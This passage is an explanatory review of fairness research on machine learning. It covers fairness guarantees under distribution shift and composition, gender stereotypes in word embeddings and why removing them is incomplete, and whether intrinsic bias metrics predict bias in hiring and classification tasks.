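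The designer does not have to know the task, but the guarantee is useful only for tasks where the encoding separates qualified from unqualified people well. Shen and colleagues think the other tasks matter less, because predictions for them would be inaccurate and people would be unlikely to use them. This seems optimistic for hiring, because an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have performed and so may use an inaccurate screener for years.

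In *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) prove that fair representation learning methods have fundamental limits even when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

### When the change is limited

A developer who doesn't know the next population may still know roughly how different it could be. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, calculate how much a gap can grow in that case. One of their bounds concerns covariate shift, in which the mix of people in each group changes but the chance that a person with given features is qualified does not:

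new gap ≤ old gap + √(pₐ(1 − pₐ)Vₐ) + √(p_b(1 − p_b)V_b)

The gap is for demographic parity, and pₐ is the old pass rate in group a. Vₐ measures how much that group's mix of applicants has changed. Each kind of applicant has a ratio, its share of the new pool divided by its share of the old one, and Vₐ is the variance of this ratio over the old pool.

When the résumé screener moved to the second employer, the share of group a that it passes rose from 30% to 60%, and the share it rejects fell from 70% to 40%. The ratios of new share to old are 2 and 4/7, and if nothing else about the mix changed, Vₐ is about 0.43. The term for group a is 0.3 and the term for group b is 0.1, so the bound is 0.4, equal to the actual gap. But the formula ignores the direction of change. If group b's pass rate had risen to 40% instead of falling to 20%, the bound would still be 0.4, while the actual gap would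 be only 0.2.

Chen and colleagues also consider label shift, in which the share of qualified people changes but the qualified and the unqualified each look the same as before. The equalized odds gap then does not change. The demographic parity gap can grow by at most the change in each group's qualified share times the difference between the screener's pass rates for that group's qualified and unqualified members, summed over the two groups. Demographic parity therefore depends more on who applies when the screener is more accurate. Suppose the screener passes 60% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified in group a. If the qualified share there rises from 40% to 60%, the group's pass rate rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. In group b the screener passes 30% of both, so a change in the qualified share does not affect the pass rate.

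The researchers tested the bounds on about 1.6 million US census records, using models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with sex as the sensitive attribute. When they trained a model on a state's 2014 data and used it on the same state in 2018, the bound was higher than the actual growth in the demographic parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. When they moved models between states, the bound was useful only for some of the passing scores they tried. Neither the change of year nor the change of state fitted the assumptions exactly. The bounds for covariate shift and label shift also cannot simply be added together when both shifts happen at once.

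The covariate-shift formula has a further problem that matters more for unseen contexts. If the new pool contains a kind of résumé that never appeared in the old one, such as a Portuguese nursing résumé, the formula would divide by zero, so it gives no bound. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) instead measures change with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one population into the other. This distance can stay finite when new kinds of résumés appear. But someone has to decide how far apart two résumés are, which is not obvious when they are in different languages.

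### When somebody knows what has changed

The cause of a change can matter more than its size. For example, even a large change in the sizes of the groups doesn't change the gap between them. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives the general conditions. The demographic parity gap carries over from one setting to another if, within each group, the system's inputs have the same distribution in both. The equalized odds gap carries over if, within each group, the inputs have the same distribution in both settings for people who have the disease in question, and also for those who don't.

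To check such conditions, an analyst draws a graph of what causes what, then uses a sample from the new setting to test which parts of the graph differ there. Schrouff and colleagues did this for two medical systems, neither of them a language system. They trained one to identify skin conditions from photographs, using 12,024 cases from two US states, where the largest gap in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 percentage points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the gap was 12.86 points. Patients in the Colombian data were older, some skin conditions were more or less common among people of the same age and sex, and the photographs differed too, so none of the conditions being checked held.

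The other system predicted which intensive-care patients would stay more than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on general units at a Boston hospital and tested it on the same hospital's cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both, so comparing the two gaps would have shown no problem. But the system was less accurate for patients aged 45 to 64 than for others in the general units, and more accurate for them in the cardiac units.

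The researchers then tried to remove the unfairness by adjusting the predictions until the age groups had equal error rates in the general units. This reduced the accuracy gap in those units from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, however, the accuracy gap rose to 11.4 points, and the equalized odds gap rose from 0.05 to 0.16. A developer who tested the correction only in the general units would have concluded that it worked.

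These tests need data from the new setting, so they can't support a guarantee made before that setting is known. With a small sample, the tests may also miss a real difference, and the analyst's graph may be wrong. Schrouff and colleagues recommend using the method to find problems, not to prove that something has stayed the same.

### Fair parts in an unfair system

Even without distribution shift, a fairness guarantee for one component may not hold when that component is combined with another. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives a small example, restated here in terms of job applications. A hospital invites strong applicants to interview with probability 1, middling ones with probability 0.75 and weak ones with probability 0.5. Everyone in group b is middling, while half of group a is strong and half is weak. Each group's average probability of an invitation is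 0.75, so the hospital satisfies demographic parity.

Now suppose everyone applies to two such hospitals, which decide independently, and what matters is getting at least one interview.

| | Chance at one hospital | Chance of at least one interview from two |
|---|---|---|
| Group b, all middling | 75% | 1 − 0.25² = 93.75% |
| Group a, strong half | 100% | 100% |
| Group a, weak half | 50% | 1 − 0.5² = 75% |
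| Group a, average | 75% | 87.5% |

Both hospitals treat the groups equally, yet group a ends up 6.25 points behind. Dwork and Ilvento regard this violation as something of a technicality because individuals' chances have moved closer together, with the gap between strong and weak applicants falling from 50 points to 25.

The advertising example is more troubling. An employer and a seller of household goods compete for one advertising space on a web page, and the seller outbids the employer whenever both bid. Suppose the seller bids for 60% of new mothers and 10% of everyone else (the percentages are invented), which may be reasonable for someone selling cots. Qualified new mothers then see the job advertisement 40% of the time and other qualified people see it 90% of the time, although the employer bids for all of them equally. If the employer notices that too few women see its advertisement,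 it can bid more for women. This may equalise the figures for men and women by reaching more women without children, while the seller continues to win the space for mothers. The employer may not be allowed to collect the information that would reveal this.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks on which people can differ, and any way of settling competing bids, some pair of individually fair rules produces an unfair result when combined. In advertising, their remedy is to choose at random which advertiser gets the space before looking at the person, then apply that advertiser's fair rule. The page then shows fewer advertisements, because the chosen advertiser may not want to reach that person.

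Information can combine in the same way inside a single system. Suppose an application form has two yes-or-no questions. Members of group a always give the same answer to both, members of group b always give opposite answers, and each answer is equally common in both groups. Neither answer alone reveals a person's group, but a rule that passes people whose answers match passes all of group a and none of group b. Lechner and colleagues use an example of this form to show that nobody can judge the fairness of one feature without knowing which others the system uses. Anthis and colleagues apply the problem of composition to products that join several models, such as a chatbot that writes the instructions for an image generator.

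### How much the worst case matters

The impossibility proofs use populations built by selecting applicants according to the screener's decisions, not sampled from those that employers encounter. A milder version of these populations could arise without deliberate selection if only one group rewrites its résumés to suit the screener. Lechner and Ben-David accept that the worst selection of applicants may be unlikely, but they expect almost any change in who applies to affect fairness to some degree.

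The size of the effect depends on how contexts vary, which the theorems do not address. Suppose the screener's pass rate for each group averages 30% across employers and varies on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, independently of the other group's rate. About one employer in six would then have a gap above 10 points, and practically none would have a gap of 40. Large gaps would be rarer if the two groups' pass rates tended to rise and fall together. These figures are invented, and developers usually lack the real ones. The dermatology result suggests that an ordinary move from one country to another can produce a gap that patients would care about, but two medical systems are too few to show how often this happens.

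The theorems rule out the general certificate of fairness to which Anthis and colleagues objected. Adversarial fairness is an especially unrealistic aim for a general-purpose language model, since a malicious employer could instruct the model to prefer one group, and only the model's refusal would prevent this. The theorems still allow a narrower promise. Lechner and Ben-David recommend that anyone who claims to guarantee fairness state which tasks and populations the guarantee covers, ideally in a form that people can test on a sample of limited size. For the résumé screener, which started with no gap, a developer could promise a demographic parity gap of at most 10 points as long as neither group's pass rate moves more than 5 points from 30%. An employer could check that condition on its own applicants if it knew each applicant's group.

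## How do word embeddings acquire stereotypes, and why is removal incomplete?

The impossibility theorems concern the worst that could happen to someone who relies on a fair encoding, while word embeddings are a case where researchers tried to make one. An embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, called a vector, and companies can use the same vectors for web search, translation or sorting résumés. In 2016, researchers found strong gender stereotypes in a popular embedding and published a method for removing them, hoping that people could then use the embedding in any application without amplifying the stereotypes. Three years later, two other researchers recovered much of the gender information from the corrected vectors.

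### From neighbouring words to vectors

A program learns an embedding by recording which words occur near each other in a large body of text. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) studied an embedding built from about 840 billion words of web text using a method called GloVe. GloVe counts the words that occur together within a 10-word window, then compresses the counts into 300 numbers for each of 2.2 million different words. With so few numbers per word, the program has to rely on patterns that many words share.

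Word embeddings give similar vectors to words with similar neighbours, even if those words never occur together. "Nurse" and "receptionist" may seldom appear in the same sentence, but if both often appear near "she", "her" and "shift", their vectors will be close. In this way, a stereotype in the text can produce a cluster of words. It can also produce a direction. Subtracting the vector for "he" from the vector for "she" gives a vector that points roughly from words with masculine neighbours towards words with feminine ones.

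Counts of word pairs would miss some of the stereotypes that embeddings acquire. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, note that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", because writers tend to leave out what they take for granted. The vector for "nurse" is still closer to "female", since it reflects all the words that appear near "nurse".

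Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the matching numbers in u and v and adds the results. ‖u‖ is the length of u. For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

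Differences between vectors also carry meaning. In the embedding that Bolukbasi and colleagues studied, which Google had trained on news articles, "man" minus "woman" roughly equals both "king" minus "queen" and "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". The researchers had a program generate 150 word pairs that differed in the same way as "she" and "he", and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each pair. At least half the workers called 72 pairs appropriate, such as "queen" and "king", and at least half called 29 stereotyped, such as "nurse" and "surgeon".

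### The Word Embedding Association Test

In psychology, the Implicit Association Test measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do. Caliskan and colleagues adapted the test for word embeddings as the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which uses cosine similarity instead of reaction time.

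The tester chooses two sets of target words of equal size, X and Y, and two sets of attribute words, A and B. The association of a word w is its average similarity to the words in A minus its average similarity to the words in B:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

The effect size compares the two target sets:

d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / standard deviation of s over all the target words

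In a small invented example, each word's vector has two numbers. Set A contains only "he", with the vector (1, 0), and set B contains only "she", with (0, 1). Set X contains "engineer" and "programmer", and set Y contains "nurse" and "librarian".

| Target word | Vector | Cosine with "he" | Cosine with "she" | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| engineer | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| programmer | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
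| nurse | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.68 |
| librarian | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

The average of s is 0.44 for X and −0.44 for Y, and the standard deviation of the four values is 0.50. The effect size is therefore 0.88 / 0.50, or about 1.76, out of a maximum of 2.

To check whether chance could explain such a result, the tester splits the target words into two equal sets in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large. Four words allow only six such splits, so even the most extreme one has a one-in-six chance of occurring at random. With eight words in each set, there are 12,870 splits, and chance is much easier to rule out.

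Caliskan and colleagues ran ten such tests with word lists from earlier studies of people, and found the expected association every time. These are five of them:

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size in people | Effect size in the embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| European-American names, African-American names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
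| Male names, female names | Career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| Mathematics, arts | Male words, female words | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| Young people's names, old people's names | Pleasant, unpleasant | 1.42 | 1.21 |

The two columns of effect sizes are not directly comparable, because one describes variation among people and the other among words. Another of the ten tests used names from a field experiment. Economists had answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the names, and applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In the embedding, European-American names were also closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50.

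The embedding also contains accurate information about society. Across 50 occupations, the association between an occupation's name and female words had a correlation of 0.90 with the percentage of its American workers who were women in 2015. The program learns both the fact that most nurses are women and the stereotype that nursing is women's work from the same counts. For this reason, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) argued in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, an early draft of the paper, that an algorithm alone could not remove prejudice. An association is a prejudice because of the harm it does, and recognising that harm requires knowledge of the society.

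The WEAT score, d, measures how cleanly the two sets separate, so a faint but consistent association can score as high as a strong one. If all four values of s in the invented example were a tenth as large, the standard deviation would also be a tenth as large, and d would still be 1.76. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

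A tester who never thinks of caste won't choose the words that would reveal caste bias. *What are the biases in my word embedding?* (2018) addresses this with an algorithm that automatically generates association tests from an embedding and a list of names. Crowd workers judged that the associations it found largely matched human stereotypes.

### Subtracting a gender direction

The removal method of Bolukbasi and colleagues has three steps.

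1. **Find the gender direction.** They took ten pairs of words, including "she" and "he", "woman" and "man", and "Mary" and "John". The differences within the pairs were not exactly parallel, partly because words have other uses, such as "man" in "man the station". The researchers therefore calculated the single direction that best accounts for all ten differences. Call it g, and give it length 1.
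2. **Neutralize.** For every word that is not gendered by definition, they removed the part of its vector that lies along g, then rescaled the vector to length 1.
3. **Equalize.** For pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", they made the two vectors identical except along g, where they are equal and opposite.

The second step requires a list of words to leave alone. The researchers used dictionary definitions to find 218 gendered words, such as "brother" and "queen", then trained a classifier that extended the list to 6,449 words in a vocabulary of 3 million. They treated the rest as neutral.

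As an invented example, suppose each word has three numbers, g is (1, 0, 0), and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48). The part of "nurse" along g is

(nurse · g) g = 0.6 × (1, 0, 0) = (0.6, 0, 0)

Subtracting it leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48). This vector has length 0.8, so dividing by 0.8 gives the neutralized vector (0, 0.8, 0.6).

After neutralizing, "nurse" may still be closer to one word in a gendered pair than to the other. If "grandmother" is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "grandfather" is (−0.6, 0, 0.8), their cosines with the neutralized "nurse" are 0.64 and 0.48. The third step, equalizing, replaces the last two numbers in each vector with their average across the pair, 0.4 and 0.4. It then sets the first number to 0.825 for "grandmother" and −0.825 for "grandfather" to keep each vector's length at 1. Both cosines are then 0.56. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted to correct cases like "babysit", which was much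 closer to "grandmother" than to "grandfather". They acknowledged that equalizing also discards useful distinctions, since "grandfather", unlike "grandmother", is also a verb meaning to exempt something from a new rule.

The method worked well in its developers' own tests. Of the 150 generated word pairs, the share that at least half the crowd workers called stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The word that best completed "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". The embedding's score on a standard set of analogy puzzles stayed at 57.0.

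### Recovering what the method removed

In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether the neutralized words still carried gender associations. They examined the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues and gender-neutral GloVe, a 2018 method that trains an embedding to put most gender information into the last number of each vector so that users can delete it.

One experiment used the 500 most male-associated and 500 most female-associated words in the original embedding, excluding words that are gendered by definition. A standard algorithm then sorted the 1,000 corrected vectors into two clusters without gender labels. Another experiment trained a classifier on 1,000 words to predict whether a word had been male- or female-associated, and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be right about half the time in both experiments.

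| | Original embedding | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| Clustering, gender-neutral GloVe | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, Bolukbasi and colleagues' method | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| Classifier, gender-neutral GloVe | 98.65% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg also looked at each word's nearest neighbours. After the first method, "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". They counted how many of a profession's neighbours had been male-associated in the original embedding, and compared this with the profession's own original association. The correlation was 0.747 before removal and 0.606 after. With gender-neutral GloVe it barely changed, from 0.820 to 0.792. On WEAT, male and female names still differed in their association with career and family words.

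The cluster and classifier results cover only the words most strongly associated with a gender, and some of those words have meanings related to gender. "Breastfeeding" and "bra" were among the most female-associated, and a classifier that groups them is partly picking up what they mean. This objection is weaker for the professions, since the definition of a receptionist does not involve being a woman.

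### Why one direction is not enough

Extending the invented example shows how the association survives. In this table, the first number in each vector is again its part along g.

| Word | Original vector | Neutralized vector |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) | (0, 0.8, 0.6) |
| receptionist | (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | (0, 0.6, 0.8) |
| captain | (−0.6, 0.64, −0.48) | (0, 0.8, −0.6) |
| mechanic | (−0.6, 0.48, −0.64) | (0, 0.6, −0.8) |

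None of the neutralized vectors has a component along g, but the third number is positive for the two jobs stereotyped as female and negative for the two stereotyped as male. "Nurse" still has a cosine of 0.96 with "receptionist" and 0.28 with "captain". If an employer trains a résumé screener on past decisions by managers who preferred men, the screener can learn to mark down résumés whose words have a positive third number. It will then also mark down résumés for words that never appeared in the training data, such as "hairdresser", if their third number is positive. Gonen and Goldberg regard this as a more realistic route to discrimination than an offensive analogy.

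Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so a classifier can detect gender even if each dimension carries only a little information about it. Suppose that in each of 100 dimensions, the averages for male- and female-associated words differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, and that the dimensions vary independently. The best guess from any one dimension would be right 54% of the time, but a classifier using all 100 would be right 84% of the time. These numbers are invented, but *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) reports that researchers argued in 2020 that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions.

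Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that neutral words could be associated with each other through gender. In their embedding, "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football". They measured this effect by removing the gender direction, g, and calculating the share of two words' similarity that disappeared. For "receptionist" and "softball", it was 67%. But this measure captures only the gender associations that lie along g. In the invented example, removing g reduces the similarity of "nurse" and "receptionist" from 0.974 to 0.96, so by this measure gender accounts for 1.5% of it.

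To keep the embedding useful, the method also had to leave most similarities between words unchanged. If "nurse" stays near "caregiver" and "caregiver" stays near "receptionist", the cluster stays together. The unchanged score on the analogy puzzles was a sign that most of the structure, including the stereotyped part, had survived. A designer could remove more dimensions but might lose information that another task needs.

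### Other languages and places

Embeddings trained on different English texts can have very similar stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked occupations from most female to most male in the news embedding and in one trained on web pages, and found a rank correlation of 0.81. Where the text comes from may matter more. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2026) compared embeddings of 2018 Twitter posts from 99 countries and 51 US regions, and related differences in their gender bias to statistical gaps between men and women in education, politics, economics and health.

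Developers can also move an embedding into another language. They train one embedding per language, then rotate one set of vectors so that words with the same meaning are close together. A system trained on English examples can then process Spanish text. *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer* (Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) measures how this affects gender bias. For each of 257 occupations, it compares the distance between the masculine form and male words such as "he" with the distance between the feminine form and female words such as "she". The bias score is the average difference between the two distances, so 0 would mean no gender bias by this measure.

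English scored 0.0830 by itself and 0.0639 after alignment to Spanish, a fall of 23%. Spanish rose from 0.0803 to 0.0889 when aligned to English, which was the usual target for alignment, but fell to 0.0634 when aligned to German. Aligning English to Turkish, which has no grammatical gender, reduced the English score further, to 0.0592, but the aligned vectors were then much worse at matching words to their translations.

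Zhao and colleagues also trained systems to identify people's occupations from short online biographies with names and pronouns removed, and measured the average gap in accuracy between men and women in the same occupation. They trained on gender-balanced English biographies, then adapted the system with a small number of Spanish ones. The gap on Spanish biographies was 8.0 percentage points with vectors aligned to English and 4.5 with vectors aligned to Spanish. With the original, unbalanced biographies, the gap was 2.8 points with alignment to English and 3.5 with alignment to Spanish. The choice of alignment affects the result, but these figures do not support a general rule about which language to choose.

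### Vectors that depend on the sentence

The embeddings described so far are static, meaning a word has the same vector wherever it appears. For example, "grandfather" has one vector for both the relative and the verb. Contextual models, including ELMo and BERT from 2018 and large language models, instead calculate a new vector for each occurrence of a word from the text around it.

This makes bias harder to measure and remove, because there is no longer a fixed table of vectors to test and correct. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) describes a version of WEAT that inserts the target and attribute words into template sentences. The score then depends partly on the templates, so a test with "This is a nurse" may reveal little about bias in a page-long reference letter.

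Contextual models have gender associations too. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the static vectors with a multilingual version of BERT, the system became more accurate, but its accuracy for men and women still differed by 4.2 points on Spanish biographies, 4.9 on German and 8.8 on French. When they trained it on English biographies and transferred it to these languages, the gaps were 5.5, 7.5 and 9.0 points, although the transfer tests covered only occupations common to all the languages.

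### Embedding models in search and hiring

Companies now use embedding models that turn a whole passage into one vector. A search engine can compare a query's vector with those of millions of documents, and a recruitment site can compare a job description with résumés in the same way.

These vectors contain a great deal of information about gender. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested nine models on 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles, half of them men's and half women's. When the applicants' biographies included names and pronouns, a classifier given the vector of a biography, together with data such as education and experience, identified the applicant's gender with 97% to 99.5% accuracy. With names, pronouns and titles removed, accuracy was still between 74.5% and 80.2%. The highest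 figure was for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and the lowest for fastText, a static embedding, so the more advanced model retained more gender information.

A hiring system can learn to use that information if doing so helps it match its training data. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys trained models to imitate hiring scores that were biased by gender, then checked how many of the top 100 applicants by unbiased scores each model also placed in its top 100. With text-embedding-3-large and the full biographies, the model included 96% of the men who belonged in the top 100 and 47% of the women. With the edited biographies, it included 86% of the men and 71% of the women. The bias came from the scores, and the vectors let the model reproduce it.

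*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) used text-embedding-3-large to embed admissions files (résumés, essays, letters and transcripts). Given the embeddings for a randomly chosen woman and man, a simple model could tell which was the woman 99.6% of the time. *ConFit v2* (2025), which describes a system for matching résumés to jobs, reports that adding gender information to the training résumés widened the gender gap in one version's rankings by about 10%. Men wrote 72% of the résumés that stated a gender.

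*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) traces how gender affects the scores that five small search models give to documents. The researchers gave the models pairs of documents that differed only in a gendered word, then copied internal values from one document's calculation into the other's to see which values accounted for the difference in score. The gender signal was already present in the input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each word before it considers the context. A few components in the last layers then passed the signal on to the final score. These components also detect whether a document contains the words of the query, so changing them to remove the gender signal could make the search results worse.

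Gendered wording affects rankings more in some models than in others. Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring*, built a test from 4,019 synthetic freelancer profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. For 669 of these profiles, they made a twin with the same skills and experience but the other gender's pronouns, word endings and job titles, such as "développeuse" for "développeur" in French. In languages with grammatical gender, current models did not always rank the twins equally, and the size of the effect differed markedly between models of similar size. Larger models were not consistently fairer, and some models searched accurately while treating the twins relatively equally. The twins differ only in grammatical cues, so the test does not measure how a model responds to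 a woman's first name or a gap in her career.

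## Do biases in embeddings and pretrained models carry over to new tasks?

A company that builds a résumé screener on another firm's model needs to know whether the screener's decisions are fair. A stereotype in the model matters to the company only if it affects those decisions. Researchers measure bias in the model with intrinsic metrics, such as WEAT, and bias in the decisions with extrinsic metrics, such as the difference between false negative rates for men and women. If intrinsic metrics reliably predicted extrinsic ones, a developer could test a model once and learn something about the fairness of every later use, including unanticipated ones.

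The bias transfer hypothesis holds that stereotypes a model learns in pretraining persist after fine-tuning and cause harm in the new task. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) named it in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*.

The hypothesis raises two questions, one about prediction and one about intervention. The first is whether, out of ten models, the one with the best intrinsic score will produce the fairest screener. The second is whether removing a stereotype from one model will make the screener built on it fairer. The answers can differ. For example, if the same prejudices appear in both the pretraining text and the fine-tuning records, the model's stereotypes would match the screener's biases even if removing the stereotypes changed nothing.

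### Predicting task bias from an intrinsic score

Much research on removing bias from embeddings assumed that a better WEAT score would mean a fairer application. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues knew of no study that had confirmed this, so they tested it on hundreds of trained models (*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, 2020).

The researchers trained embeddings with two common methods, word2vec and fastText, and made many versions of each, some with weaker stereotypes than the original and some with stronger ones. For some versions, they deleted sentences from the training text. Deleting some sentences about female housekeepers weakens a stereotype, and deleting some about male housekeepers strengthens it. For others, they adjusted the finished vectors, moving "she" and "housekeeper" farther apart or closer together. They avoided methods like that of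 Bolukbasi and colleagues because these leave words in the same clusters and so might improve the WEAT score without affecting any task.

They then used each version in a system for one of two tasks. The first was coreference resolution, or working out who a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the pronoun refers to the physician, and a biased system makes more mistakes when "she" replaces "he". The second was detecting hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. Here they compared the system's precision (the share of flagged tweets that are hateful) and recall (the share of hateful tweets that it flags) for tweets about different groups.

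No relationship between WEAT scores and task bias held across the experiments. The closest was a moderate positive correlation in coreference systems using word2vec, but those using fastText showed none. In English hate speech detection, bias in recall rose with the WEAT score when the researchers adjusted finished vectors, but fell as the score rose when they changed the training text. In Spanish, they found no reliable positive correlation for bias concerning either women or migrants. The choice of embedding method could also reverse the bias. Before any adjustment, English systems using fastText were 10 points more precise on hate speech aimed at men than on hate speech aimed at women, while those using word2vec were 4 points less precise.

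The Spanish experiments also required a new version of WEAT. The existing version used literal translations of the English word lists, and nearly all the Spanish abstract nouns for both science and art were grammatically feminine. Words that share a grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors, so the test was partly measuring grammar.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the two metrics had mostly measured different stereotypes. For example, one WEAT test concerned mathematics and the arts, while the coreference test concerned occupations such as physician and secretary. They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of the embeddings, using both the original WEAT lists and new lists drawn from each task's data. They also added a comparison between tweets in African-American English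 and white Americans' English. The table gives the range of correlations between WEAT and task bias.

| Task and attribute | Original word lists | Lists matched to the task |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the word lists made WEAT a good predictor of bias in coreference, but it remained a poor predictor for hate speech detection. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because a coreference system has to link an occupation to a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures. Whether a tweet is hateful depends on the whole tweet, and a hateful word can appear in a harmless one.

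The high correlations also depended on knowing the task in advance. Katô and Miyao took the occupations from the coreference test and used those words and their near neighbours to strengthen or weaken the stereotypes. A developer cannot take word lists from a task that does not exist yet. Even when the WEAT score was zero, the coreference system's F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was still about 0.1 higher on sentences that fitted the stereotype than on those that contradicted it.

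Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, looked for correlations between the two kinds of metric across 19 pretrained models, including BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They examined gender, race and religion, and scored each model by how much its results varied between groups. One intrinsic metric was a version of WEAT for words in sentences. Another measured how much naming a group raised the probability of a pleasant or unpleasant word. For the extrinsic metrics, the tasks were detecting toxic comments, detecting hate speech and completing sentences taken from Wikipedia.

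For toxicity and sentiment, the correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.73, and only a few were both positive and statistically significant. For stereotypes, which the researchers measured with a different pair of tests, none was significant. Matching the metrics sometimes raised the correlation. Replacing the pleasant and unpleasant words in the WEAT-style test with words from toxic and non-toxic comments raised its correlation with the toxicity of completed sentences from 0.21 to 0.91 for gender, but left it at 0.41 for race. Only 12 of the 19 models could complete sentences, so a few unusual models could change these figures considerably.

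Task bias can also change while the model, and therefore its intrinsic score, stays the same. Cao and colleagues gave GPT-2 five prompts and generated 100 sentences from each at two temperature settings, which control how random the model's word choices are. A classifier scored 4.6% of the sentences as negative at a temperature of 0.5 and 15.6% at 1.0.

A developer also has to choose among intrinsic metrics that give conflicting results. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a survey of metrics for contextual models, found that results were often incompatible when researchers used different template sentences or took the vectors from different parts of the model. One metric seemed to track some form of task bias, but the survey recommended testing for bias in the task itself.

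### Changing the model before fine-tuning

A bias measure that predicts poorly across models could still identify something worth removing from a particular model. Steed and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa, a 2019 model, on two classification tasks.

The first task, like that of Zhao and colleagues, is to identify people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed. The dataset contains more than 400,000 biographies across 28 occupations. For each occupation, the researchers divided the share of women the system classified correctly by the share of men it classified correctly, using "she" or "he" in the original biography to identify gender. A ratio below 1 for surgeons means the system fails to recognise female surgeons more often than male ones.

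In the second task, the system learns from just under 130,000 comments to decide whether a comment from Wikipedia's discussion pages is toxic. The researchers measured how often it wrongly flagged harmless comments that mentioned any of 50 identity terms, such as "gay" or "Muslim".

They altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning in three ways:

- They replaced all the pretrained weights, the numbers a model learns in training, with random ones, so that the model had learned nothing before the task.
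- They added random noise to its word embeddings.
- For the biographies, they applied SentDebias, which estimates the directions associated with gender and subtracts them, much as Bolukbasi and colleagues did for static embeddings.

SentDebias reduced the intrinsic bias but had almost no effect on bias in the task. However strongly the researchers applied it, the system was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a male surgeon as a female one. One possible reason, discussed in the previous section, is that subtracting a few directions leaves gender information elsewhere in the vectors. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because a model that started from random weights, with no pretraining, learned nearly the same biases from the biographies. Across occupations, its biases had a correlation of 0.93 with those of the pretrained version.

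The unaltered RoBERTa did show some relation between intrinsic and task bias. The correlation was 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. To find out where it came from, Steed and colleagues fitted a regression, which estimates how much an outcome changes with one factor while the others stay the same. For the biographies it had this form:

log(task ratio) = β₀ + β₁ × intrinsic bias + β₂ × share of women in the fine-tuning data + controls

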